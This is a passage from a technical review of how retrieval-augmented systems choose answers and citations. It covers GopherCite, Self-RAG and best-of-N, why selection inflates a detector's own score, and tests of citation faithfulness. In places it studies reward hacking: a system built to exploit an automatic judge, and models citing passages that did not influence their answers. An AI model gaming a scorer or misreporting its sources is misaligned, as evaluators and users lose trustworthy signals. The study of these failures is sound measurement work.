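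More candidates brought diminishing returns, and on ELI5, fewer of the answers selected from the generator with reinforcement learning were plausible as N grew. Menick and colleagues don't explain this. The reward model may be better at scoring the match between answer and quotation than the quality of the explanation, so choosing from more candidates would select more answers that merely repeat their source. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside. The quotation supported this almost word for word, but raters found the answer implausible. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) likewise found that best-of-N became less reliable on hard prompts as N grew, though only in a small test with film reviews.

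The test sets were small, with 115 questions from Natural Questions and 121 from ELI5. Menick and colleagues started with 307 from Natural Questions, but raters could skip questions, and only 115 had a rated answer from every system. Bohnet and colleagues object that Menick and colleagues say little about why raters skipped the other 192, which makes the 80 percent hard to interpret.

This is a serious objection to the absolute figure. The system gave good answers to 92 of the 115 rated questions. Its rate over all the questions would be 30 percent if it had failed on all 192 missing ones, and 93 percent if it had succeeded on all of them. The true rate is surely well inside that range, but raters may have skipped the questions that were hardest to judge. The objection is weaker for the comparison between one answer and the best of 64, because both used the same questions.

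The ELI5 questions were also easier than usual, because Menick and colleagues kept only questions whose top Reddit answer contained a link. Such questions are more likely to have a supported answer.

### Withholding answers with low scores

Even the best of 64 answers may be poor. GopherCite can therefore return "I don't know" when the highest reward score is below a threshold *τ*. *Coverage* is the share of questions it still answers:

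$$\text{coverage}(\tau)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_i r(q_j,a_{ji},c_{ji})\ge\tau\right].$$

The bold 1 equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Engineers have to choose the threshold for the N they will use, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than a single score.

When GopherCite answered only 70 percent of the questions in Natural Questions, more than 90 percent of its answers were supported and plausible, compared with 80 percent when it answered all of them. On ELI5, the rate rose from 67 to more than 80 percent. The reward score was a better guide to which questions to skip than the probability the generator assigned to its own answer.

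A threshold also withholds good answers. Out of 100 questions from Natural Questions, GopherCite gives about 80 good answers without a threshold. At 70 percent coverage, it gives about 63 good answers and 7 bad ones, so the 30 it withholds include roughly 17 good answers and 13 bad ones. By the same calculation, it withholds about 11 good answers and 19 bad ones on ELI5. The threshold is more worthwhile when bad answers are common or when a bad answer does much more harm than no answer.

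Menick and colleagues point out that GopherCite's 90 percent exceeds the 83.5 percent for the human-written reference answers. This comparison favours GopherCite because the human answers covered every question, and people might also do better if they could skip the questions they were least sure about.

### Choosing one sentence at a time

Best-of-N has to accept or reject a long answer as a whole, even if its first paragraph is good and its second is bad. *Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead selects among parts of an answer. Its generator also acts as the detector, using special labels that it writes along with the text.

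Before each sentence, the generator predicts whether it needs to search. If so, the retriever supplies several passages, and the generator writes one candidate sentence from each. It then labels the passage as relevant or irrelevant, the sentence as fully, partially or not supported, and the sentence's usefulness on a scale from 1 to 5. The score of a candidate sentence *y* written from passage *d* is

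$$f(y,d)=p(y\mid q,d,\text{text so far})+w_{\text{rel}}s_{\text{rel}}+w_{\text{sup}}s_{\text{sup}}+w_{\text{use}}s_{\text{use}}.$$

Each *s* is the probability of the best label of its kind, such as "fully supported". The default weights are 1 for relevance and support and 0.5 for usefulness. The software keeps the two highest-scoring versions of the answer so far, extends each and repeats the process. With this method, called *beam search*, a promising answer can still be chosen despite one weak sentence.

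Here are invented scores for two candidates in the lighthouse example. For simplicity, the first term is averaged per word, because the probability of a whole sentence would be tiny.

| Candidate | Text probability | Relevance | Support | Usefulness | Total with support weight 1 | Total with support weight 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From B: "Keepers first lit the lamp in March 1871." | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 2.55 | 1.60 |
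| From C: "The lighthouse was first lit in 1871." | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 2.05 | 1.75 |

The support score changes the winning answer from C to B. Engineers can adjust the weights for each application without retraining the generator, or reject any sentence labeled "no support".

Asai and colleagues had GPT-4 label several thousand examples of each kind and trained a smaller model to reproduce those labels. The smaller model then labeled 150,000 training examples, from which the generator learned to write both the text and the labels. The generator therefore needs no separate detector when it answers questions, but it may fail to detect the kinds of errors it tends to make.

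On ASQA, the results resembled those of best-of-four, with much better citations and no clear improvement in correctness.

| System | Correctness | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, trained without labels or passages | 31.0% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| Self-RAG 7B | 30.0% | 66.9% | 67.8% |
| Self-RAG 13B | 31.7% | 70.3% | 71.3% |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | 40.7% | 65.1% | 76.6% |

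Most of the improvement over Llama 2 probably comes from training, since the ordinary model hadn't learned to work with passages. Selection also helped, because results on 150 ASQA questions got worse when the search ignored the support label.

Raising the weight on support increased citation precision but lowered MAUVE, an automatic measure of how closely a system's text resembles human writing. Asai and colleagues explain that longer and more fluent answers tend to contain more claims without full support. A high weight therefore favours brief, cautious sentences. Gao and colleagues found that MAUVE is also sensitive to length, so some of the apparent loss of fluency may reflect shorter answers. The 7-billion-parameter version was sometimes more factually precise than the larger one because it wrote less.

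Self-RAG is now dated because it was built on Llama 2, but researchers still use it for comparison. *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026), for instance, used the 7-billion-parameter version as a baseline.

Li and Ng's system, Think&Cite, searches more widely. For each new sentence, the generator writes a search query, reads three passages and writes a sentence with citations. If the passages are poor, it can first revise the query. The software stores the alternatives as a tree in which each branch is a different partial answer, and it repeatedly chooses a branch to extend. It picks the branch *b* with the highest value of

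$$V(b)+0.2\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(\text{parent of }b)}{N(b)}},$$

where *V* is the branch's average score so far and *N* counts visits. The square root is larger for branches that the software has seldom tried, so it doesn't commit too early to one that happened to start well. The score adds a measure of writing quality to citation F1, which comes from the same T5-11B detector that Gao and colleagues used. With up to 30 rounds and three new sentences per round, the generator may write about 90 candidate sentences for an answer of at most six.

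| GPT-4o on ASQA | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.1% | 89.5% | 87.1% |
| Without the citation score | 46.7% | 81.3% | 80.4% |
| Without the tree search | 42.1% | 78.2% | 75.0% |

Unlike in the ChatGPT experiment, using the support score here also improved correctness, by 3.4 points. This is probably because each branch involves its own search, so choosing a well-supported branch can bring in facts that were not in the other branches' results. The citation results need more caution because the detector that guided the search also measured the outcome, and no human raters checked how much of the gain was real.

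### Choosing citations and steering words

A cheaper kind of best-of-N leaves the wording alone and samples only the citations. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, sampled ten sets of citations for each statement *r* and chose between them by influence instead of support. If *E* is the set of cited sentences and *C* is everything the generator read, the score is

$$\log P(r\mid E)-\log P(r\mid C\setminus E).$$

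The score is high when the generator is likely to write the statement given only the cited sentences and unlikely to write it given everything else. Suppose the probability of "1871" is 80 percent given only passage B and 20 percent given everything except B. Citing B then scores ln(0.80/0.20), or about 1.4. If the probabilities for passage C are 40 and 50 percent, citing C scores about −0.2. Like other influence scores, this one helps little when the generator has memorised the answer.

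On a benchmark of questions about long documents, selection raised citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.5. This gain is smaller than in the ChatGPT experiment, but GPT-4o judged the citations without taking part in selecting them, so mistakes shared by selection and judging are less likely to have inflated it. On average, only 4.8 of the ten citation sets were different, so there were fewer options to choose from.

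Chuang and colleagues also tested a deliberately crude rule that always picks the longest set of citations. On questions that need facts from several documents, this rule raised citation recall from 60.8 to 66.5 percent but lowered precision from 77.9 to 73.6 percent. Choosing by their own score raised recall to 67.2 percent and precision to 81.0 percent. The two methods look almost the same if only recall is measured.

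Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Decoding*, don't sample several answers at all. They adjust the probability of each word as the generator writes it. The generator makes two predictions for the next word, one from the question and the passages ($p_{\text{full}}$), and one from the passages alone ($p_{\text{ret}}$). Both also take account of the answer so far. The software combines them as

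$$p_{\text{new}}(w)\propto p_{\text{full}}(w)^{1-\eta}\,p_{\text{ret}}(w)^{\eta}.$$

The weight *η* is between 0 and 1. Suppose the generator has memorised the wrong year and gives "1874" a probability of 60 percent and "1871" 30 percent. Based on the passages alone, the probabilities are 10 percent for "1874" and 80 percent for "1871". With *η* at 0.5, "1871" becomes twice as probable as "1874".

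The weight rises when the two predictions disagree and the retriever's scores are high. In one biography, it was 0.66 for a year of birth and 0.64 for a birthplace, but 0.06 for the word "The". The method therefore mostly affects names, dates and other facts, and leaves the rest of the sentence almost unchanged.

With Llama-3-8B as the generator, choosing among several answers by their support score raised citation F1 from 47.5 to 58.6 and correctness from 42.5 to 50.2 percent on the three datasets Gao and colleagues used. On Natural Questions, the share of answers with supporting evidence rose from 62.1 to 74.8 percent, and exact match rose from 41.2 to 47.6 percent. MAUVE stayed about the same. All these measurements were automatic.

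Shihab and colleagues' method doubled the time to write each word from 12.5 to 25 milliseconds, which is roughly equivalent to the computation needed to sample two answers. They didn't compare it with best-of-N, so it isn't clear which makes better use of the same amount of computation. A detector could also choose among several answers written with their method, though neither approach can correct a mistake in the passages.

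## Why selection inflates the detector's own score

In the ChatGPT experiment, the detector measured a larger gain from selection than human raters did. Some inflation is expected whenever a system picks the highest of several imperfect scores. A detector scores some passages too high and others too low, and these errors partly cancel over many randomly chosen passages. But the highest-scoring passage is more likely than the others to be overrated. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and pays too much.

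### False positives in a pool of ten

Suppose a detector outputs only yes or no. It accepts 90 percent of the passages that support an answer and wrongly accepts 5 percent of those that don't. Assume its errors on different passages are independent. Each pool contains ten passages. For 41 percent of answers, about the same share as for CORA, exactly one of the ten supports the answer, and for the rest none does.

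If no passage supports the answer, the probability that the detector accepts at least one anyway is

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40.$$

If one passage does support it, the probability that the detector accepts at least one of the ten is $1-0.10\times0.95^{9}$, or about 0.94. The detector therefore reports a support rate of

$$0.41\times0.94+0.59\times0.40\approx 0.62.$$

At most 41 percent of the answers can have real support, so the reported rate is at least 21 points too high. The true rate is below 41 percent because the detector sometimes accepts a wrong passage as well as the right one. If the system chooses at random among the accepted passages, about 30 percent of answers get a citation that supports them.

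The table repeats the calculation for other pool sizes, always with one supporting passage for 41 percent of answers.

| Passages in the pool | Unsupported answers with a false positive | Support rate reported by the detector | Real support rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% | 41% |
| 10 | 40% | 62% | 30% |
| 50 | 92% | 95% | 14% |

The detector's estimate is almost exactly right with a single passage, because there is nothing to select and its misses and false positives nearly cancel, but the same detector's estimate is far off with 50 passages.

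Real detectors usually do better than this because they give graded scores, and a passage that supports the answer tends to score higher than one that doesn't. With reranking, for instance, CORA's human-rated support rate came within 4.5 points of its ceiling.

The assumption of independent errors is also unrealistic. Passages in the same pool often resemble each other, so a detector that wrongly accepts one may wrongly accept several. In the extreme case, it would accept every passage for 5 percent of the unsupported answers and none for the others, so a larger pool would add no false positives. But 5 percent may be too low for passages on the right topic. AttrScore-3B wrongly accepted 46 percent of the unsupported pairs from SciFact.

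Running the detector again doesn't remove errors of this kind. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Mackenzie (2026) found that language models consistently overrated passages that didn't meet the user's need, often with high confidence. Passage length and superficial word cues could also sway the models. Mackenzie studied relevance judgments, but the harbour board history could mislead a support detector in much the same way because it contains "1871" in the wrong context.

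### Larger pools in practice

In *Drowning in Documents*, Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues (2024) tested whether rerankers that score relevance benefit from having more candidates, as engineers often assume. They measured the share of relevant documents that reached the top ten across 87 combinations of dataset, retriever and reranker, with pools of up to about 5,000 documents.

Reranking beat the retriever alone for at least one pool size in 85 percent of the combinations on academic datasets and 89 percent on company datasets. But in 53 percent of the academic combinations and 44 percent of the company ones, a reranker that had helped with a smaller pool did worse than the retriever alone with the largest pool. The largest pool gave the best result in only 3 percent of the academic combinations and 15 percent of the company ones.

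Jacob and colleagues read examples of the rerankers' choices and ruled out relevant but unlabelled documents as the main explanation. For a medical claim about children in Gabon, one reranker placed a document describing a combined sink and dishwasher fourth, though the retriever had ranked it 4,616th. An error that affects one document in a thousand will occur about five times in a pool of 5,000, and the retriever's low score can't prevent it if the reranker ignores that score.

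Results for pools of up to 100 candidates are mixed. In *BRIGHT+* (2025), a small reranker did worse with 100 candidates than with ten, and worse than no reranking. In *RidgeRank* (2026), two rerankers of scanned documents did better with 100 candidates than with five. Their scores for ordering the top five results rose from 63.7 and 65.2 out of 100 to 70.2 and 70.5, though one of them peaked at 71.1 with 20 candidates. RidgeRank combines its own score with the retriever's, which may be why it does well with a larger pool.

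Adding candidates can also waste money. In *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026), going from 50 to 100 candidates roughly doubled the cost but brought in only eight more documents known to be relevant and made no clear difference to the final ranking. None of these experiments measured support, so they show only that the problem is plausible for attribution detectors with large pools.

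### How far best-of-N moves the answers

Sampling more answers gives a detector more chances to make a mistake, just as a larger pool does. The usual measure of how strongly best-of-N selects is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the generator writes answer *y* in a single attempt, and $\pi_N(y)$ the probability that best-of-N returns it. Then

$$D(\pi_N\|\pi)=\sum_y \pi_N(y)\log\frac{\pi_N(y)}{\pi(y)}\;\le\;\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

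To derive the bound, let *u* be the share of the generator's possible answers that score lower than a given answer. For a single random answer, *u* is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the best of *N*, its probability density is $Nu^{N-1}$, which is concentrated near 1. Under best-of-N, the average of $\log u$ is $-1/N$, so the average logarithm of this density is $\log N+(N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]=\log N-(N-1)/N$.

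Earlier papers treated the bound as the exact divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper limit. If the generator has two equally likely answers and one scores higher, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, however large *N* is. The bound is therefore loose for short answers, where many samples may be the same word or year, and much tighter for long answers that rarely repeat.

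The bound grows slowly, from 0.64 for four answers to 3.2 for 64 and 5.9 for 1,000. But a rare kind of answer can become common even when the divergence is small. If the generator writes some kind of answer 1 percent of the time and the detector always gives it the top score, best-of-64 returns it 47 percent of the time.

### When real quality rises and then falls

*Over-optimisation* means raising a score so far that it stops tracking what it was meant to measure, or begins to harm it. Some authors use the word only for harm. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), for example, defines it as the range in which true quality falls as the score rises.

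Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this inflation develops in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed too many measurements to afford human ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences. They then selected answers with a small model and scored them with the large one.

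The small model's score kept rising as *N* grew, while the large model's score rose and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the change in the large model's score was close to

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where α and β depend on the small model. The score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Because divergence grows so slowly with *N*, the decline can take a long time. If quality peaked with 16 answers, the whole gain wouldn't disappear until *N* reached about 4,200. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted those for up to 60,000.

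Larger reward models and more training data gave better results and less over-optimisation. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence. These experiments used general instructions without citations, so the shape of the curve probably matters more for attribution than its exact numbers.

Random noise can explain an inflated score, but not necessarily a fall in quality. Suppose the score is the sum of true quality *X* and independent noise *Z*, both normally distributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton show that the expected share of a rise in the score that reflects real quality is

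$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

If quality and noise vary equally, half of the improvement in the detector's score is a real gain in quality. Stronger selection then makes the score overstate quality by a larger amount, but quality still rises.

Quality falls if the highest scores go to bad answers. Suppose that 50 percent of a generator's answers are supported, 49 percent are unsupported and score poorly, and 1 percent are unsupported but score higher than everything else. The answers in this last group might closely copy a passage but change one important detail. Best-of-N then returns a supported answer with probability $0.99^N-0.49^N$, the chance that the sample contains at least one supported answer and none of the high-scoring unsupported ones.

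| Answers sampled | Accepted by the detector | Actually supported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 50% |
| 6 | 99% | 93% |
| 16 | 100% | 85% |
| 64 | 100% | 53% |
| 200 | 100% | 13% |

The real rate is highest with six answers. With 64, selection has lost almost all of its benefit, but an engineer who looks only at the detector's verdicts would see no problem.

Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that, as *N* grows, true quality rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. The theorem is too general as stated. If one answer in 10,000 scored higher than the misleading ones and really was supported, real support would rise, fall, and then rise again at a very large *N*. The theorem does hold if quality has at most one turning point as the score increases, as in the table.

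Several experiments have found the rise and fall. GopherCite's answers to ELI5 questions became less plausible as *N* grew. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the same pattern for accuracy on school mathematics problems. Penalizing unusual answers, which the reward model is less likely to score reliably, kept accuracy improving with more samples.

Repeated sampling has a similar limit when the detector gives only a yes or no. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied systems that generate computer programs until one passes a set of tests. More attempts can't reduce the probability that a passing program is wrong. In question answering, if half of the generator's answers to a question are supported, 95 percent of those accepted by a detector with the error rates used earlier would be supported, but that share would fall to 49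 percent if only 5 percent of the generator's answers are supported.

More attempts mostly help the system find an answer the detector accepts on hard questions, where an accepted answer is least trustworthy. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below ten once they counted the harm from wrong answers. Training the generator against the detector can make the problem much worse, because it can produce answers that the original generator would almost never write.

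### Agreement on systems and on single answers

The most direct evidence of inflation in attributed question answering comes from Bohnet and colleagues' comparison of AutoAIS with human ratings. The two had a correlation of 0.96 across systems. For systems that didn't use the detector to select passages, AutoAIS ranged from 7 points below the human rate to 0.8 points above it, so if anything it slightly underestimated the human rate.

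When the detector had also chosen the passages, human ratings were lower than its scores would predict based on the other systems. Bohnet and colleagues attribute this to the detector's much weaker agreement with people on single answers. The passage it scored highest was not necessarily the one people preferred.

A high correlation between systems is compatible with many individual errors. Consider again a detector that accepts 90 percent of supported answers and 5 percent of unsupported ones. If a system's real support rate is *s*, the detector reports

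$$0.9s+0.05(1-s)=0.05+0.85s.$$

This is a straight line, so the correlation across many systems would be almost perfect, even though the detector misjudges between 5 and 10 percent of answers. The line holds only if those two error rates stay the same. Selection changes them because it favors answers that the detector wrongly judges to be supported. In the earlier example with ten passages, the real support rate was 30 percent. The line predicts a reported rate of about 30 percent, but the reported rate was 62 percent.

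Search evaluations have the same weakness. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) describes a system designed to exploit a publicly known automatic judge in the TREC 2024 evaluation. The judge ranked it 5th, but human assessors ranked it 28th. Reranking with a language model's judgements can also bring real improvements. In *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024), reranking a baseline system with a judging prompt moved it from 7th to 3rd place in the automatic evaluation and from 9th to 4th in the human one. The automatic ranking alone could not have shown that this improvement was real.

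### Measuring a gain fairly

The model that selected the passages or answers should not also measure the improvement. Bohnet and colleagues followed this rule for their reranked systems, leaving AutoAIS scores out of the results table and reporting only human ratings.

Human labels are the best alternative. Raters should judge the citations from before and after reranking without knowing which is which. Using the same questions for both makes the comparison more precise. Suppose reranking fixes 60 citations out of 400 and spoils 30, raising the support rate from 30 to 37.5 percent. The standard error of the 7.5-point gain is about 2.3 points, compared with about 3.3 points if each rate came from a separate set of 400 questions.

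A different detector is cheaper, but it may make the same mistakes, especially if it comes from the same model family or was trained on the same data. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that adding judges can make a system more likely to accept wrong answers when the judges miss the same errors. It also found that wrong answers from stronger generators pass a fixed check more often, so engineers should remeasure a detector's errors whenever they change the generator.

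Testing the detector on isolated examples isn't enough. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, point out that accuracy on such examples may not predict how well a model chooses among many candidates. An engineer who plans to choose from 50 passages should test the detector on sets of that size.

The ceiling also has to come from human labels. Counting the answers for which the detector accepts at least one passage overestimates it, as in the earlier example, where this count gave 62 percent instead of 41. Labelling pools of ten passages for 100 questions takes 1,000 judgements, but the labels can be reused for new rerankers as long as the answers and pools stay the same. Engineers should also report whether the answers are correct, because best-of-N can change them.

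It also helps to repeat the measurement with several pool sizes or numbers of answers. If the detector's support rate keeps rising while the human rate levels off or falls, selection has gone too far. Khalaf and colleagues show how to find the best *N* from one set of labelled answers. Let $r(u)$ be the share of answers at rank *u* that raters find supported. The expected support rate for best-of-N is then

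$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du,$$

and engineers can calculate it for each *N* without generating any more answers. The labels have to cover the very highest scores, however. With *N* at 64, the top 1.1 percent of answers determine half of the result, and a random sample of 100 would contain only about one of them.

The system can also select less aggressively by choosing an answer at random, with a higher probability for higher-scoring answers, instead of always returning the top one. Khalaf and colleagues tested this with a reward model deliberately made misleading for the top 5 percent of answers. With about 50 or more samples, a well-chosen degree of randomness gave answers whose true score was about 10 percent higher than with ordinary best-of-N. They knew the true scores in that experiment, but in a working system, choosing the right amount of randomness again requires trustworthy labels.

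### A detector that saw only part of the evidence

An independent detector can still give the wrong result if the software passes it the wrong text. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) compared two systems that answered 13 questions about 24 research papers. One system retrieved passages from the papers, and the other browsed a wiki that a language model had written from them. GPT-5.4 checked whether the cited text supported each claim in the answers.

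The scoring script cut every cited passage to its first 1,500 characters. Retrieved passages were usually about 2,500 characters long and wiki excerpts about 430, so the cut affected 128 of the retrieval system's 132 cited claims and none of the wiki's 241. With the passages cut, GPT-5.4 found full support for 40.2 percent of the wiki's cited claims and 18.9 percent of the retrieval system's, which made the wiki's citations initially seem much better.

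When Cochran reran the check with full passages, 57 of the 132 verdicts changed. Only 19 changed in a control run that kept the passages truncated, so ordinary variation between runs can't explain the difference. The order of the two systems also reversed. With full passages, 53.8 percent of the retrieval system's claims were fully supported, compared with 41.5 percent of the wiki's.

The corrected ranking isn't reliable either. Two people labelled 100 of the claims and agreed with each other on 94. GPT-5.4's labels matched theirs on 54 and 50 claims before the correction and on 69 and 65 afterwards, short of the 70 percent minimum Cochran had set in advance. According to the two annotators, 78 percent of the retrieval system's sampled claims had support, compared with 78 or 86 percent of the wiki's. The study therefore doesn't establish that either system cites better.

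Comparing the verdicts with human labels exposed the fault. Repeating the check would not have done so, because GPT-5.4 gave fairly consistent verdicts on the same truncated text. The same fault in a reranker would also bias its choice towards passages that happen to have their evidence near the beginning.

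## What a support score does not measure

Selecting passages by support score favors those the detector overrates, but even a detector that made no mistakes would determine only whether a passage supports the answer. The passage might still be wrong, or might have had no effect on what the generator wrote. Other passages in the pool might contradict it, and the answer might not help the person who asked.

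### False answers with real support

Menick and colleagues measured the gap between support and truth on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common false beliefs. The fine-tuned version of GopherCite wrote 16 answers to each question, and the reward model chose one. Raters found 59.3 percent of the chosen answers supported and plausible. In a second test, raters judged the same answers without the quotations, using TruthfulQA's lists of correct and incorrect answers, and found only 22.2 percent both truthful and informative.

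In the second test, 96.9 percent of the answers were informative but only 22.4 percent were truthful, so almost all of the failures were untruthful answers. Since 59.3 percent of the answers were supported and plausible, at least 36.9 percent (59.3 − 22.4) were supported and plausible but false, even if every truthful answer was also supported and plausible. Adding quotations hardly helped, since the underlying model, Gopher, had already given truthful and informative answers 21.2 percent of the time without them.

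Asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, GopherCite answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*, whose hero is a fireman with that job. The answer passes the AIS test because, according to the summary, firemen do burn such houses. But the user reads the answer without the words "according to the summary". The instructions to GopherCite's raters were stricter than AIS, requiring them to reject any answer they knew to be false. They accepted this one anyway, and their comments suggest they knew it wasn't literally true.

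Sometimes there is no passage to quote in support of the true answer. GopherCite answered that drinking Red Bull gives you "wings", citing the company's slogan, and few pages deny this claim. When asked how much of the brain people use, it correctly answered "all of it", because there are articles that correct the 10 percent myth. TruthfulQA is deliberately difficult, so the gap between supported and true answers is probably much smaller for ordinary questions.

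An obvious addition to a support score is a check on the quality of the source. A list of approved sites can't cover every subject, and even Wikipedia contains errors, so the system has to assess unfamiliar sources. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, had a language model assess the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before it answered TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 85.03 to 85.19 percent, or about one more correct answer in 600 questions. The test was small and preliminary, and the system was already checking for conflicts between the documents, which may have left less to gain. Still, the result gives little reason to expect much from simply asking a model which sources to trust.

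### Support without influence

A reranker that chooses a citation for a finished answer would cite the local newspaper for "1871" even if the generator had remembered the year from its training data. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation *faithful* only if the passage both supports the statement and helped to cause it. They describe citations added after the fact as unfaithful by design, since nothing in the procedure depends on how the generator reached its answer. (The reranker may of course pick an influential passage by luck.)

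Wallat and colleagues tested whether a generator that writes its own citations does better. They used Cohere's Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that was trained to cite sources. For each question, the model read five passages and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers then took a short statement from the answer, usually two to four tokens long, and added it to the end of a different passage. In the lighthouse example, this would be like adding "1871" to the visitor guide. They ran the model again and checked whether it now cited the altered passage.

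Researchers altered passages to mislead Command R+, which then cited the altered passage in 12 percent of cases when it was a random one, in 57 percent when it was relevant but previously uncited, and in 55 percent when the first answer had already cited it for something else. Because of this setup, the 57 percent doesn't estimate the share of citations that are unfaithful in ordinary answers, although other papers often repeat it as the share of unfaithful citations. Citing the altered passage also doesn't show that the answer came from memory, since the original passage was still there and the model may have read the fact in it and then cited the wrong place.

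Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and added a control in which they planted nothing. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words from this answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary.

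With relevant but uncited passages, the citation moved in 9 to 15 percent of cases on three datasets based on Wikipedia, and in 3 percent on one based on web pages. The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited these somewhere in its answer 79 to 90 percent of the time after planting, but it had cited all of them without planting. Wallat and colleagues' 55 percent is therefore hard to interpret without a similar control. Khan and Bhuyan also note that the planted words are in the altered passage, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They didn't check by hand how often this explanation fits.

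An experiment on a model's internal state also suggests that citing and answering can be partly separate. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B simple questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and copied parts of its internal state from one run to the other. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document. The model's internal state at the answer was not among the strongest influences. They studied only one small model and mostly one-fact questions, so larger models may work differently.

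### Changing or removing the passage

A more direct test of influence is to change the fact in the passages. For the lighthouse, engineers could replace "1871" with "1893" throughout the pool and ask the question again. If the generator writes "1893", the answer came from the passages, and if it still writes "1871", the answer came from memory. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran this test on six open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in *Cited but Unused*. Between 1.2 and 15.7 percent of the answers they could classify came from memory. In the four larger models, 89 to 100 percent of the answers from memory had a citation.

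These rates depend on how far the researchers moved the date. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers from memory was 4.6 percent when the year changed by 2 to 5, 8.2 percent when it changed by 18 to 40, and 16.3 percent when it changed by 120 to 200. It is reasonable for a model to reject an absurd date, so 4.6 percent is probably the best guide to normal use. The 14-billion-parameter model often reported the planted date but added that it looked wrong. The passages' titles also affect the measured rate. When Abbas and colleagues first ran the test, they forgot to change the dates in the titles, and the rate for Qwen2.5-7B was 18.7 percent instead of 8.2.

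Abbas and colleagues also found that an NLI detector could not tell which answers came from memory, and they argue that no support check can. For unaltered passages, this must be right, since the newspaper supports "1871" equally well whether or not the generator used it. But their experiment doesn't demonstrate this, because they had removed the original date from every passage. None of the 35 answers that Qwen2.5-7B gave from memory had support in the passage it cited, so a perfect detector would have rejected them all. The detector they tested gave those answers a higher average score than the others (0.33 compared with 0.21), which shows that it was bad at detecting a changed date.

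To test whether a model answered from memory, engineers are most likely to remove the cited passage and see whether the answer changes, as in the training of the legal reranker. This check identified answers from memory only weakly, with an AUC between 0.54 and 0.67 across the six models, partly because another passage may contain the same fact.

In *One Fact, Many Places* (2026), Yuan, Yao and colleagues studied this problem in long documents such as financial reports, where the text may repeat a number from a chart. They took questions that four models had answered correctly and whose key fact appeared more than once. When they masked only the place that the benchmark gave as the source, 76 to 94 percent of the answers stayed correct, compared with 20 to 53 percent when they masked every copy they had found. For roughly half of the answers, removing a single source would wrongly suggest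 that the model hadn't needed the document. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 answers per model, and masking every copy can't show which one the model read.

A better signal compares the probabilities the generator gives to possible values of the disputed fact with and without the passages. It had an average AUC of 0.79 in Abbas and colleagues' tests, but this still wasn't good enough for flagging suspect citations. If missing an answer from memory is *c* times as costly as a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile only when the share of correct flags exceeds

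$$\frac{1}{1+c}.$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, flagging is worthwhile only when more than half of the flags are correct, and the best model reached 45 percent. It can still be worthwhile if a miss is several times worse than a false alarm. The underlying problem is that the signal mostly measures whether the generator can answer without the passages. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of the answers, but it followed the altered passages in 191 of these cases.

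### The case for citations added afterwards

This matters little to a reader who only wants to check an answer. To verify "1871", the reader needs the newspaper report, which is equally good evidence whether or not the generator used it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, distinguish *corroborative* sources, which support an output, from *contributive* ones, which influenced it. They argue that different tasks need different kinds of source. For example, a lawyer needs corroborative sources to check whether a generated document complies with local law, and contributive ones to find out which earlier documents the model borrowed from.

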